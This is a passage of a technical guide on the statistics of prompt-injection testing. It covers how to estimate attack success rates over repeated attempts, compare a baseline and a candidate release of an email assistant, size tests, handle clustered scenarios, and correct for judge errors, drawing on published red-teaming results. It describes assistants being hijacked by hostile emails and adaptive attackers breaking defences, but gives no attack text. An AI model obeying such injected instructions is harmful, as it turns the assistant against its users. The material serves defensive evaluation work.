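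### Why repeated tries have to be measured

Calculating ASR at k from the success rate for one attempt, p, requires assuming that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. Under those assumptions, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so ASR at k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table below tests this formula against several published results. The first three rows come from the July benchmark, the Opus 4.5 figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the last row from the Opus 4.6 computer-use result that VentureBeat reported.

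| Model | One attempt, reported | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost exactly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and the error is largest when p or k is large, most likely because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Breaking the same scenario again doesn't raise the measured success rate, and neither do more attempts at a scenario that never breaks. In the newsletter example, the formula gives both bundles a 23% chance of a break within five attempts. That is right for bundle B, where every newsletter has the same 5% rate. In bundle A, the one bad newsletter is almost certain to work within five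 attempts and the others never do, so the average is just under 10%.

Opus 4.6's 78.6% fits this explanation, since 11 broken scenarios out of 14 would give that rate and later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. If 11 of 14 were broken here, all 200 attempts failed in each of the other three, even though more than one in six attempts succeeded overall.

Opus 5's results in coding and computer use are even better evidence, because the attempt-level rates were nearly equal and Shade had 200 attempts per scenario in both. The formula predicts that about two thirds of scenarios will break on each surface, but 32.5% broke in coding and 7% in computer use. A formula that takes only p and k as inputs can't produce such different results from nearly equal inputs.

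Because the formula overshoots, it can reasonably serve as a rough, cautious upper limit for a fixed set of attacks, though the limit is often too loose to be useful. It fails as an upper limit when the attacker learns between attempts, because p then rises during the session.

Fitting a better curve to a few measured points doesn't reliably predict success over more attempts either. Two hypothetical models can both match GPT-5.6 Sol's results. In the first, attacks succeed 14% of the time per attempt in 22% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest. In the second, the success rate per attempt is 40% in 5% of scenarios and 1.16% in the rest. Both give about 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% within 15, but within 100 attempts the first gives 22% and the second gives 70%. A team that has measured only up to 15 attempts can't tell which kind of model it has, so it has to test 100 if its attackers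 can realistically make that many.

### What else changes the number

An attack success rate depends on the attacker and the whole system, so it can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic repeated several of the July tests in its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's attack success rate in coding rose from 0.56% to 2.68% of attempts, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 13 to 27. Most of the increase is probably because the September tests included the fallback to Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response.

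A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, then succeeded in 90.93% of its coding attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. The old version's success rates were 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, so a team that relied on them would have concluded that Opus 5 was the safer of the two in coding. Anthropic considers the new attacker more powerful than those it expects in practice, partly because it was trained on the same 40 scenarios used for the test, but the old attacker had that advantage too.

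When attacks nearly always succeed eventually, the scenario-level rate can hide an improvement that the attempt-level rate shows. The strong attacker broke all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 both with and without probes, so its scenario-level rate was 100% either way, but the probes cut the attacker's attempt-level rate from 90.93% to 18.21%.

The September card also gives separate counts for Fable 5.1 and its fallback, Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. All 2,826 attacks that Fable 5.1 handled itself failed. Dividing the overall success rate by the fallback's share implies that nearly nine in ten of the attacks sent to Opus 4.8 succeeded. The classifier chose which requests to pass on, so the two models did not face the same mix of attacks, but the gap is large enough that it is hard to attribute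 the successes to traffic volume alone. On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, the fallback made no noticeable difference, with one success in 1,653 runs on the fallback and four in 5,471 on Fable 5.1.

Small configuration errors can matter as much as the choice of model. Gray Swan discovered that its earlier tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had run with thinking on, because a new default enabled it whenever the tester left the setting blank. The July card had reported a computer-use attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking. With thinking actually off, the rate was 3.57%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from one to four. A deployer that trusted the July figure and disabled thinking to save money would have faced about nine times the attack success rate it expected. A team can prevent this error by setting every option explicitly.

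By September, the benchmark had changed to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but both the test and the fallback rules were different, so the increase doesn't show whether Opus 5 became weaker. A team that adds attacks to its own suite also has to rerun the baseline.

### What the published figures leave out

Fable 5.1 had the best result on the September benchmark, with a 1.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. That average combines 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. It rests on only five successful attacks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Anthropic breaks down the rate by surface for Fable 5.1, but gives only combined rates in its discussion of other developers' models.

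Uncertainty about test conditions also weakens comparisons between developers. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but reached other developers' models through their public services, which may include such protections. In September, the most resistant of those other models was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most had rates between 24% and 53%. A buyer can't tell from these figures whether any of those models had protections switched on. If some did, their underlying models are weaker than the figures suggest; otherwise, a customer who could add protections might get better results.

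Anthropic's cards also have gaps for its own products. Its browser tests ran Claude Cowork, an agent product, with no safeguards and with auto mode. Cowork never runs without safeguards, and customers who leave auto mode off still have the probes. The cards give no browser result for Cowork with the probes but without auto mode, so those customers see only the rates for weaker and stronger protection than theirs. The tables also don't list successes by scenario, so a deployer can't tell from them whether the attacks succeeded in scenarios like its own.

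OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness evaluations that these tests no longer separate them. An attack success rate near zero on an older benchmark therefore gives a deployer little help in choosing between two recent models. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, to find weaknesses that the existing tests miss.

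The published numbers also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor in November, about two months after the September card. The email team can use a developer's results to decide which vectors to test first, but its baseline has to come from attacks on its own bundle, with the prompt, tools and filters in place.

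## How can a team tell a real regression from noise?

Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed 2% of the time, and the team sends it 300 hostile emails. The expected number of successes is six, but about one run in seven would produce two or fewer, or ten or more, even with no change to the bundle. A team that only compares two counts will therefore sometimes block a harmless change or release a harmful one. Statistical methods can show how big a difference has to be before chance becomes a poor explanation, and how many attacks it takes to detect a difference that matters.

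### The uncertainty in a single rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true rate. If the team repeated its test many times and worked out an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook version is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n)

where p̂ is the measured rate and n is the number of independent attempts. The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in p̂. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve.

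*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this approach for LLM evaluations and recommends that developers publish standard errors with their scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the approach gives confidence intervals that are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

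That error is modest, but the approximation is worse for attack tests because their success rates are so close to zero. If no attack succeeds, p̂ is 0 and the textbook interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the team had proved the system perfectly secure. Even a large test can have this problem, because many attempts don't guarantee the reasonable number of successes that the approximation needs. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of never working in a test of 1,000, so at least 37% of such tests would give an interval that misses the true rate.

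The Wilson interval avoids the collapse. It includes every true rate p for which the measured rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error worked out from p instead of p̂. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate that would produce the observed count or a lower one 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate that would produce the observed count or a higher one 2.5% of the time. It covers the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method.

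| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 129 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% | 0% to 2.8% |
| 6 of 300 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 4.3% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 18 of 300 | 3.3% to 8.7% | 3.8% to 9.3% | 3.6% to 9.3% |

The first row is the browser result that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 with auto mode on. A one-sided bound is more natural for a count of zero, since the only open question is how high the true rate could be. The bound is the rate p at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)¹²⁹ = 0.05 and p is about 2.3%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of scenarios, gives almost the same answer. So the clean result is compatible with a true rate of one broken scenario in 44. Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one broken scenario, which gives an upper bound of about 3.6%, so these results aren't enough to conclude that Opus 5 is safer in that configuration.

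Ten attempts at one scenario share a task and a target, so they are not independent. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would therefore give a bound that is too low, 0.23%. The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios like those Anthropic selected.

A test with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass a 520-prompt test without a single failure 59.4% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is that size. Reducing the chance of a false pass to below 5% would take 2,995 prompts at that harm rate, but only 299 at a rate of 1%.

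### Comparing the baseline with the candidate

Before testing a difference between two attack success rates, the team has to make sure that they measure the same thing, because more data won't correct a mismatch. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, a prompt in effect counted as broken if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the second method got one response per prompt. An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

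Chouldechova and colleagues also reran part of that work on two older Llama models. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because successes spread to more of the prompts. A settings change could therefore help a persistent attacker without changing attempt-level ASR. The team should use the same attacks, judge and number of attempts for both bundles.

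In the constructed email example, 6 of 300 injections succeeded against the baseline and 18 of 300 against the candidate. The two Wilson intervals overlap slightly, between 3.8% and 4.3%, and it is tempting to conclude that the versions might be equally secure. But overlap is a poor test, because chance would have to push one result up and the other down at the same time. The team should calculate an interval for the difference:

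(p̂₂ − p̂₁) ± 1.96 × √(p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/n₁ + p̂₂(1 − p̂₂)/n₂)

This gives a rise of 4 percentage points, with an interval from 0.9 to 7.1. Bowyer and colleagues mention that Robert Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, is better for small samples. It gives an interval from 0.8 to 7.5, and neither interval includes zero.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which compares two separate groups, gives a p-value of about 0.02 here. For the earlier marigold newsletters, where the baseline complied twice in 200 and the candidate nine times, it gives about 0.06. That suggests a regression and is a good reason to send more newsletters.

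Both calculations treat the two sets of attacks as unrelated. If the team sends the same 300 emails to both versions, it can compare them email by email:

| | Candidate resists | Candidate is hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline resists | 280 | 14 |
| Baseline is hijacked | 2 | 4 |

The totals are still 6 and 18. But 284 emails had the same outcome on both versions, so they don't help show which version is weaker, and McNemar's test uses only the other 16. If the change had no effect, each of those 16 would be equally likely to count against either version, like a coin toss. The chance of 14 or more heads in 16 tosses is 137 in 65,536. Doubling that to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004.

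Pairing helps because it removes differences between the attacks from the comparison. Some emails are more persuasive than others, and with separate samples one version might face more of the persuasive ones. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so it shrinks when the same attacks tend to work on both versions. Pairing narrows the email team's interval, which now runs from 1.4 to 6.6 points. Without pairing, the team would have needed about 440 emails per version instead of 300 to get the same precision.

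Miller calls this reduction "free", and using the same attacks on both versions requires no extra runs, but the benefit is sometimes small. If every email had the same 2% chance of working and success were pure luck, knowing which ones beat the baseline wouldn't help predict which would beat the candidate. Running each email several times helps because averaging reduces the effect of luck, so more of the remaining variation reflects real differences between emails. The team then compares each email's success rates on the two versions instead of using McNemar's test, which handles only one outcome per email on each version. If an adaptive attacker writes different attacks for each version, the team can pair scenarios instead of emails.

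McNemar's test also can't produce a significant result when fewer than six attacks change outcome, no matter how many attacks are run. Even if every changed outcome goes against the candidate, the p-value is 0.06 with five changes and 0.03 with six.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to reduce noise, because doing so can change the expected score. In one worked example, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raises it from two thirds to three quarters. An email that hijacks the assistant one time in twenty at its normal temperature might never do so at temperature 0, so a test at 0 could miss an attack that works on the deployed assistant.

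### How many attacks are enough

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For two separate groups, the number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the baseline's and candidate's true rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.

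| Rise in attack success rate | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,320 |
| 0.5% to 1% | about 4,670 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

In every row, the expected number of successes is about 23 against the baseline and 46 against the candidate. The less often an attack works, the more attempts it takes to reach those counts, so a more secure system needs a larger test to detect a doubling. A team that cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and cuts the figure in the first row to about 900.

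With 300 emails per version, the email team would have about a 30% chance of detecting a doubling from 2% to 4%. It found the regression in the example because the rate tripled. Published test sets are often too small as well. Kaur estimates that a test using AdvBench has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that one using HarmBench, a similar set with 400 prompts, has an 18.7% chance. Kaur assumed these harm rates, so the estimates reflect the size of the test sets, not the quality of their prompts.

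Miller's version of the formula covers paired tests and repeated runs. It separates the variation between questions from the randomness in repeated answers to the same question, and divides only that randomness by the number of repeats. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repeats would help less and less, because they can't make up for having only 198 questions.

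### When attempts come in clusters

The sample-size formula assumes that trials are independent, but the Opus 5 coding test had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the total number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar outcomes are within a scenario. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if all attempts at a scenario have the same outcome.

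With 40 scenarios, m = 200 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the 8,000 attempts are worth about 380 independent ones, too few to reliably detect a rise from 2% to 4%. Running more attempts per scenario hardly helps, because at this value of r, 40 scenarios can't be worth more than 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 independent attempts.

The value of r varies widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for school maths problems generated from shared templates and about 0.037 for programming tasks taken from the same software repositories. Neither test involved attacks. For Opus 5 in computer use, the published counts imply about 0.07, but this is weak evidence because all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from one scenario. The next table shows how much three test plans would be worth at different values of r.

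| Test plan | Total attempts | Worth if r = 0.037 | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 8,000 | 957 | 383 | 54 |
| 40 scenarios, 20 attempts each | 800 | 470 | 276 | 53 |
| 400 scenarios, 4 attempts each | 1,600 | 1,440 | 1,231 | 497 |

The last plan is the best at every value of r, although it uses a fifth as many attempts as the first. Writing 400 different scenarios takes much more work than rerunning the same ones, and 400 light rewordings of the same newsletter would not count as different scenarios. Kaur similarly argues that an expert attacker who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over.

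Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten templates and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Scores varied so much between draws that a ten-point gap between two candidates could be noise.

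For a paired comparison with equal numbers of attempts, a simple correction is to calculate each scenario's change in success rate and treat those changes as the data. With 40 scenarios, the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of the 40 changes divided by √40. Part of the scenario effect cancels out because both versions face the same scenarios, so a paired test can be more precise than the design effect for a single rate would suggest.

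Even this becomes unreliable when there are few scenarios. A common alternative, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly resamples whole groups from the test to see how much the result varies. With ten templates, Qiu found that its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When Qiu instead estimated r from separate data and widened the naive interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time for ordinary success rates. A team that keeps results by scenario can estimate r from its earlier releases without running more tests. But for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, which has the same form as ASR at k, the widened intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time, so a team should treat an interval around ASR at k as rough.

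If a team only wants to know whether these 40 scenarios have become easier to break, repeated attempts will answer the question. But attackers can invent other scenarios, so a security team usually wants to generalise beyond the 40. The scenarios are then a sample, and their number limits what the team can learn.

Small differences can be misleading, as the results for Claude Mythos 5, another model in Anthropic's July coding test, show. Attackers broke 8 of the 40 scenarios without probes and 11 with them, which would suggest that the probes made the model easier to attack. But the attempt-level success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, or from about 36 successes to 33. Even if three scenarios newly broke and none became safe, which is the strongest possible case for a real increase, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. The fall of three successes is no stronger evidence that the probes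 helped. Anthropic bolds the best score in each column of its tables but warns that this ignores the margin of error.

### Many vectors, many looks

If a team tests 20 attack vectors at the 5% level and the change affected none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall rate at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each vector needs a p-value below 0.0025. The Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false alarms and sometimes detects regressions that Bonferroni misses. *PACE* (2026), a paper on restricting what AI agents may do, specifies McNemar's exact test with Holm's correction for any claim of significance,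 and resamples whole tasks when several attacks share the same task.

Corrections make real regressions harder to detect. The email result's p-value of 0.004 would no longer be significant under either method if it were the smallest of 20 vectors' p-values, though it would still be significant if it were the smallest of five. With 1,140 trials per version, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% falls from 80% to 41% at the stricter threshold for 20 vectors. Restoring the 80% chance would take about 2,170 trials per version.

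Correcting the threshold for multiple comparisons is often a poor choice for security, because a missed regression reaches users while a false alarm only leads to an investigation. The team could instead use the uncorrected threshold to flag suspicious vectors, then attack those again with fresh attempts. The correction is more useful when someone wants to announce that a particular vector got worse.

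Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem. Suppose the team checks after every 100 attacks and stops as soon as the difference is significant. Each check gives noise another chance to produce a significant difference, and five evenly spaced checks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which standard methods at a nominal 5% error rate checked six equally good models 200 times and wrongly found differences between them in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the error rate was below 4%.

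The simplest solution is to choose the number of attacks in advance and check the results once, after all of them have run. A team that needs to stop early can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that together have a 95% chance of containing the true value at every check. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval lacks this guarantee because it is valid only for a number of queries fixed beforehand. In the experiment with 200 checks, a method designed for continuous monitoring made errors in 1.6% of runs. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) extends the idea to many models at once. Its method certifies that one model beats another only when the evidence supports a gap larger than a chosen margin.

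A team can instead use Bayesian methods, which combine a prior estimate with the data to give a probability for each possible attack success rate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that these probabilities remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection, and describes stopping once the estimate is precise enough. Unlike a significance threshold, this approach doesn't cap how often a team raises a false alarm. It also requires test items in random order, a condition that an adaptive attacker breaks, and a model that doesn't drift during the test.

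### Showing that a candidate is no worse

Suppose 6 of 300 emails succeed against the baseline and 9 of 300 against the candidate. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.6, so a gate that blocks only significant regressions would let the candidate through. But the test was too small to show whether the candidate is worse. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.5, so the true rate might have more than doubled.

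Such a gate also rewards weak testing. A team that sends only ten emails will almost never find a significant difference, so nearly every candidate will pass. The gate should require evidence that a candidate has not regressed, rather than release it whenever there is too little evidence that it has.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden. The team fixes a margin, the largest rise it will tolerate, and starts from the assumption that the candidate is worse by at least that much. The candidate passes only if the data make this assumption implausible, which at the 5% level means

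(p̂₂ − p̂₁) + 1.645 × standard error of the difference < margin

With an illustrative margin of 2 points, the candidate fails because the upper bound on its rise is 3.1 points, even though the measured rise is only 1 point. Failing means the team hasn't shown the candidate to be acceptable; it doesn't show that the candidate is worse. Under this rule, running more attacks makes a good candidate more likely to pass, which gives the team a reason to test more.

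The textbook standard error fails here too if no attack succeeds against either version. It would be zero, making the upper bound on the difference zero, so the candidate would pass at any margin, however few attacks the test included. With 300 attacks on each version, Newcombe's method gives an upper bound of about 0.9 percentage points.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both kinds of gate. Each candidate had 32 "slices", or separate categories of performance, much like attack vectors. One slice was slightly worse than the margin allowed, and the other 31 had improved. With 512 examples per slice, the gate that tested for significant harm released the candidate in 99.7% of trials, while an exact non-inferiority gate released it in 2.6%. The violation was tiny, which made this close to the hardest case,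 and a gate that tests for harm would catch a large regression more often. With only one slice to check, that gate still released the harmful candidate in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 slices because the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence of harm as the number of slices grows.

The non-inferiority gate needs no such correction if the candidate must pass on every vector. A harmful candidate must pass on the vector it made worse, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other vectors there are. However, requiring a pass on every vector also makes good candidates more likely to fail. Suppose a candidate is as secure as the baseline, with a true attack success rate of 2% on every vector. With a margin of 2 points, about 610 independent trials per version give it an 80% chance of passing on one vector. Its chance of passing on five independent vectors is 0.8⁵,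 or 33%. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,100 trials per version on each vector. A margin of 1 point would quadruple these trial counts.

Testing many candidates requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data and releasing any that passed. Without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that rewrites its system prompt after each failure and reruns the same attacks is doing much the same thing one candidate at a time. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing one candidate using development data, then testing it once on data not used in the choice. If it fails, a repaired version needs either new data or a testing plan, fixed in advance, that allows for repeated attempts.

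The method can be too demanding for a small test. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, using a conservative version of the test with 35 to 37 examples of each digit and a margin of 3 points. In one set of runs, further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the gate rejected every proposed update. They haven't shown that the method can approve language-model upgrades on a realistic testing budget. If the email team used 300 emails and a 2-point margin, the gate would reject about half of the candidates that were exactly as secure as the baseline.

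## Can the attack suite and its judge be trusted?

Running more attempts reduces random error, but it can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. If the email team's attacks are out of date, or its scoring program counts a warning as a hijacking, even 100,000 attempts will give a precise but wrong estimate. These errors do the most damage when they affect one version more than the other, because they then look like a regression or an improvement.

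### Why fixed attacks go out of date

Anthropic's system cards used to include the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a fixed set of attacks covering 19 scenarios. Thousands of people had refined the attacks against the models of the time, and Gray Swan kept a selection that worked on several of those models. In its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic announced that it was phasing out ART because Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases. The benchmark could barely distinguish one model from the next, and by July 2026 Anthropic had replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark.

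A saturated suite still has some use in a release gate. If a candidate fails attacks that every recent version resisted, an edit has probably reintroduced an old vulnerability, and the team has found it with little effort. But a perfect score is weak evidence of security against new attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading a good score on fixed attacks can be. The paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive human and automated attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that work by changing the wording of the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% against an automated search that revised its attacks.

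These attackers had advantages that a stranger emailing the assistant would lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their automated search received the filter's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take.

Newer models have done much better against people attacking them directly. In a one-week contest that Anthropic held with Gray Swan, expert attackers competed for prizes across 11 new scenarios. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate of 0.19%, compared with 14.29% for the worst-performing model in the contest. These rates are per attempt, so they don't measure how many scenarios the attackers eventually broke. The original warning still holds for recent models, as shown in September when Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, succeeded much more often after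 being retrained.

### Comparing versions fairly

A fixed suite gives comparable numbers because both versions face identical attacks, but it misses new attacks. An adaptive attacker can find them, but the comparison becomes less certain because the attacker may happen to think of a good attack while testing the candidate but not while testing the baseline. A human tester who suspects the candidate is weak may also try harder against it.

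Attacks developed against an older version can make a newer one look safer than it is. In a hypothetical example, 100 wordings of a hostile email hijack the baseline and 100 hijack the candidate, but only 40 wordings work on both. The two versions are equally vulnerable, but with a suite built from the 100 wordings that hijack the baseline, the measured attack success rate would be 100% for the baseline and 40% for the candidate.

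Anthropic's coding test carries this risk because Shade learned on earlier models and then attacked the latest ones. Its success rate fell from 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 to 0.31% against Sonnet 5, but Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable because Shade had trained against Sonnet 4.6. The prize contest is a useful check because people attacked both models directly without knowing which was which. Their success rate in coding fell from 3.3% to 0.1%, so Shade's training may have exaggerated the improvement but can't account for most of it.

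A team can avoid much of this problem by running three kinds of test on both versions. A frozen set of attacks, unchanged between releases, shows whether old weaknesses have returned. A refreshed set contains attacks found since the last release through incidents, published research or the team's own testers. An adaptive search looks for undocumented attacks.

The adaptive search needs equal budgets for both versions. The budget includes earlier practice as well as the number of attempts per scenario, because an attacker that has already practised on the baseline for a month has had extra attempts at it. The team can start both searches from the same state, allow each the same computing time and hours of human help, and hide the versions' names from human testers. It should also run several searches on each version, because each search depends partly on luck.

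If a search breaks the candidate but not the baseline, the team should try the successful attack on the baseline before blaming the change. If it works there too, the search against the candidate was just luckier. If it doesn't, that isn't proof of a regression, because an attack developed against one version tends to work better on that version. The team should therefore test each version with the attacks found against the other. In the constructed example, pooling the wordings found against either version would give 160, of which 100 work on each version, and the false difference would disappear.

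Automated search can also miss attacks that people find. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in the competition, so a single tester wouldn't match them in an afternoon. For a major model change, the email team might combine a search with a few days of expert testing, and rely on the search alone for small edits to the prompt.

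### How judge errors distort the rate

Even with good attacks, something has to decide whether each one succeeded. Two numbers describe how well a judge does this. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge reports as successes, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it reports as failures. If the true attack success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

reported ASR = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

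Suppose the true attack success rate is 1%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 10,000 attempts, 100 attacks succeed and the judge catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 failures, or 99 attempts. The reported rate is therefore 189 in 10,000, or about 1.9%, and more than half of the reported successes are false. The judge is right on almost 99% of attempts, but the reported rate is nearly double the true rate because failures vastly outnumber successes.

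Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = (reported ASR + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the correction gives (0.0189 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ 0.89, or 1%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for model judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires a judge that flags real successes more often than failures. If the judge is only slightly better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the answer.

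Changes in judge accuracy can imitate a regression or hide one. The table gives constructed examples.

| Situation | True ASR | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with the original judge | 1% | 90% | 99% | 1.9% |
| Candidate with a judge that flags more | 1% | 95% | 97.5% | 3.4% |
| Candidate with the original judge, which its wordier replies confuse | 1% | 90% | 98% | 2.9% |
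| Candidate with a more accurate judge | 2% | 90% | 99.9% | 1.9% |

Security is unchanged in the second and third rows, but with 10,000 attempts on each version, a significance test would show a very clear regression, and more attempts would only make it look more certain. In the last row, the true rate has doubled, but the team would see no change.

Keeping the same judge would prevent the errors in the second and last rows but not the third. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that one set of accuracy figures can be reused for several models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. A new system prompt could easily change those rates. For example, it might make the assistant quote suspicious instructions when warning employees about them, and a judge might mistake the quotation for obedience. The team should therefore check the judge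 against human labels on outputs from both versions.

### Measuring and reducing judge error

A team has to estimate its judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of attempts that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using these estimates to correct the reported rate and giving a confidence interval with the result.

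*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, provides a worked example. Its judge, GPT-5.4, classified pairs of review comments as similar or dissimilar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8% specificity). The study's intervals came from 10,000 simulated repeats, each with newly drawn values for sensitivity and specificity, so they reflected uncertainty about the judge as well as the papers.

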